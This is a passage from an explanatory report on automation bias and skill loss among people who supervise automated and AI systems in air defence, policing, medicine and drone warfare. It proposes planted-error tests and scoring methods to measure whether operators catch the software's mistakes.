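Hawley was defending his own recommendations and gave no error rates from before and after the changes. However, the Pentagon's director of testing also concluded that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017, Hawley had become less confident that training could solve the problem. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, because people are bad at staying vigilant and stepping in suddenly. If he is right, better training will help operators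 who decide on each engagement more than those who only monitor the system.

### Meeting the machine's mistakes in training

Psychologists in Berlin have tested one part of this advice, letting trainees experience real failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported results from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it worked perfectly for about half of them and missed two faults out of ten for the rest.

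The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for two of these and a false diagnosis for the last one.

| | Only warned about failures | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

A warning alone evidently did little, while a single real failure taught the warned students nearly as much as the others had learned in training. A warning can also have too much effect, since knowing that a machine is fallible doesn't tell people when to doubt it. Dobos and colleagues told their Australian gunners that the software's labels might be wrong, and suggest that this may be why the gunners ignored the correct labels too.

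The training also had a narrow effect. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had trained with false diagnoses instead of missed alarms checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm. Operators therefore need to practise with each kind of failure. An analyst who has learned to spot Maven's wrong labels may still overlook a vehicle that the software never labelled.

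In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report a larger experiment on false diagnoses, using a similar simulation with 88 students who had first passed a test of finding faults unaided. All of them received a false diagnosis at the end of the session, and half had also received one at the start. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. In the groups whose checking the researchers compared, students who had seen an earlier failure looked at slightly more of the relevant readings but did not take significantly longer to decide. Their training seems to have reduced over-reliance without slowing them down.

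Five of the 11 students who followed the false advice had looked at every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Four of the five seem to have looked without properly taking the readings in. Requiring operators to open certain screens or complete a checklist before they can approve anything, a popular remedy, would not have helped these five and would slow everyone down.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The Berlin results fit this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some students made the mistake even after seeing the aid fail. But they suggest that training can make the mistake much rarer, at least for a while. The students were in no danger, the researchers tested them within hours, and none had months of experience with the aid. After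 a failure, their trust slowly recovered as the aid gave more correct diagnoses.

The same review links complacency to doing several tasks at once, which suggests that relieving operators of other duties might help as much as a training course would. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the problem to technical design and organisations as well as to users.

### Planted cases and first answers

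Airports refresh these lessons during ordinary work. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they found it. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers bring real ones, and supervisors can measure how many the screeners catch.

Planting a knife tests whether an airport screener can find knives, but not whether the screener will notice when detection software is wrong. Screeners miss more knives when the software has marked a different part of the image. To test for this, the airport would have to plant a software mistake along with the knife, for example by drawing a box around an umbrella.

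Police could copy this method fairly easily. The live facial recognition system would occasionally show the operator a fake alert pairing two different people who look alike. It would reveal the test after the operator had decided and before any officer approached anyone. For retrospective searches, a force could plant a list of lookalikes that does not include the suspect. If 2% of cases were tests, they would add about 2% to the operators' work.

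Armies would need more care, because a planted target must never reach a weapon. They could plant wrong targets when vetting planned strikes, weeks ahead and on a separate copy of the list. Urgent strikes leave too little time to catch a mistake in the test itself. Telling operators after each test that the error was planted should also reduce the risk, raised by Bainbridge, that they will stop trusting the computer.

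Another remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. This hasn't been proven to help in targeting. Everyone in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, so the results can't show how much doing so helps.

The procedure takes time, so a sensible compromise would be to require operators to give their own answer first in a random tenth of cases. That would preserve most of the time saved and keep a record of how well operators perform without help.

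### Losing a skill by not using it

Such a record matters because skills can fade once software takes over. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the video. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after.

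Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one more patient in 17. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The patients in the two periods may not have been comparable, because nobody assigned examinations to the periods at random and the season or the mix of patients could have changed. A trial that follows doctors forward in time and compares different levels of experience, such as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), can better separate lost skill from other causes. Experience matters because beginners may gain skill from using the software while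 experienced doctors lose it.

Like searching drone video, the work involves scanning moving images for something small and easy to miss, with software drawing attention to it. If experienced doctors can lose some of this skill in three months, analysts probably can too. However, the Polish doctors were working without AI when their detection fell. Their results show what might happen when an enemy jams a network or a police system crashes, but not whether people become worse at catching the software's errors while it is running.

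In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people in the simulated control room also had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid. How much help the software gives may therefore affect how much skill its users keep.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for skill loss. Doctors who practise this way could miss growths that the software would have found, but analysts and police operators can practise on archived images, where a mistake harms nobody.

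### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has raised a related concern, which she calls moral deskilling. As Dobos and colleagues explain it, ethical judgement is a skill that people have to exercise. They must notice what matters in a situation, weigh it, and act on their conclusion. Soldiers who leave this to software for years may be unable to do it themselves when the software has no answer or gives a bad one. They would also carry that weakness into civilian life.

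People often do wrong because they don't know the facts, so decision aids could also improve ethical choices. The researchers' statistical model implies that, in the clearer footage, the Australian trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% when he carried a camera. They would have shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes if the trainees had paid attention to them.

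Vallor's concern applies more to software that recommends a strike than to software that identifies an object as a camera. A gunner who is told that an object is a camera still has to decide what to do about it. An officer has much less to practise when the software has already weighed the military gain against the expected civilian deaths. It is not known whether officers actually lose the ability. These experiments were too short to show this, and researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out.

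### What drone pilots still have to learn

Automation is already changing what people need to know, as military drone training shows. Ukrainian schools teach people to fly small attack drones in weeks. The US Air Force spends most of a year training the pilot of a Reaper, a large armed drone that shares the sky with crewed aircraft. Much of the extra time is spent on aviation, so Reaper pilots aren't necessarily that much better at deciding what to attack.

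Hitting a target with a small drone depends heavily on the pilot's manual skill, especially in the last seconds. Target locks and camera-based navigation now do much of that flying. As these tools spread, a beginner should be able to hit a vehicle almost as reliably as a veteran.

But neither tool teaches the beginner which vehicle to hit. Hawley calls it a myth that more automation means operators need less expertise, and drone pilots are a good example. An army could use the time saved on steering to teach pilots to recognise vehicles, signs of surrender and the ways the software fails. It could instead shorten the course, and an army short of soldiers will be tempted to. Hit rates would not show which choice it had made, because striking an ambulance also counts as a hit.

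### Trusting an AI planner

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials of AI planning tools, also provides more evidence about the tools than about the people using them. In the autumn 2025 round, the best tool greatly outperformed people working by themselves. Henley reports that operators also came to trust the tools more. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, came to see them as a good starting point and described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions". The organisers said they had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

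The growing trust may have been justified, but the published results don't include how often operators noticed a plan that would not work. The Royal Australian Air Force doesn't give this figure either in its summary of an earlier round, where it says AI sped up decisions without replacing operators' judgement. In the Berlin simulation, trust also rose while the aid kept giving correct answers, and students who had seen only correct answers were the most likely to follow a false diagnosis. The Air Force could include a few plans with a hidden flaw, such as a route longer than the aircraft's fuel allows, and count how many the operators approve.

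Michael Hay, a US Army psychologist, wants similar tests at the Army's combat training centres. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he proposes comparing rested units with sleep-deprived ones, and giving soldiers AI that is degraded or wrong. He also wants to know whether soldiers react differently to confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured symbols. The tests should include whole crews. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper ones, and talked to each other less before acting.

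### Measuring whether operators are competent

Completing a course is weak evidence of competence, and so are trainees' ratings of their own skills. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, developed a desktop course that taught Patriot crews to reason through difficult engagements. It used invented missions and did not need to simulate classified equipment, so other forces could afford something similar. Soldiers reported significant improvement in six of 11 areas. But they were rating themselves, and the students in Berlin who had only heard a warning might also have rated themselves as well prepared.

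Hawley and Mares would instead judge operators on standard scenarios of known difficulty. People who check a machine's output need separate scores for rejecting wrong recommendations and accepting right ones. A police force could test its operators with lookalike faces to find out whether they reject, say, 80% of false alerts, and then estimate how many innocent people its officers will stop.

A handful of test cases is too few to measure how well an operator catches errors. An operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. Planting four errors a week would supply about 200 in a year. A force that wants to judge a training course rather than an individual can reach that number sooner by pooling everyone's results.

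The force should score missed alarms separately from false ones, since practice with one may not help with the other. It should also test people without the software to see whether their skill is fading, and repeat all the tests after six months of routine work. Scoring the software alone on the same cases would show whether adding a person improves the result.

The pass mark should depend on how much harm a mistake can do and how often the current software is wrong. Some operators will fail, and the force must be prepared to retrain them or give them other work. If most fail even with good images and plenty of time, the force needs a different safeguard. If operators pass in the classroom but miss planted errors at four in the morning, the force should review its shift schedules before changing the course.
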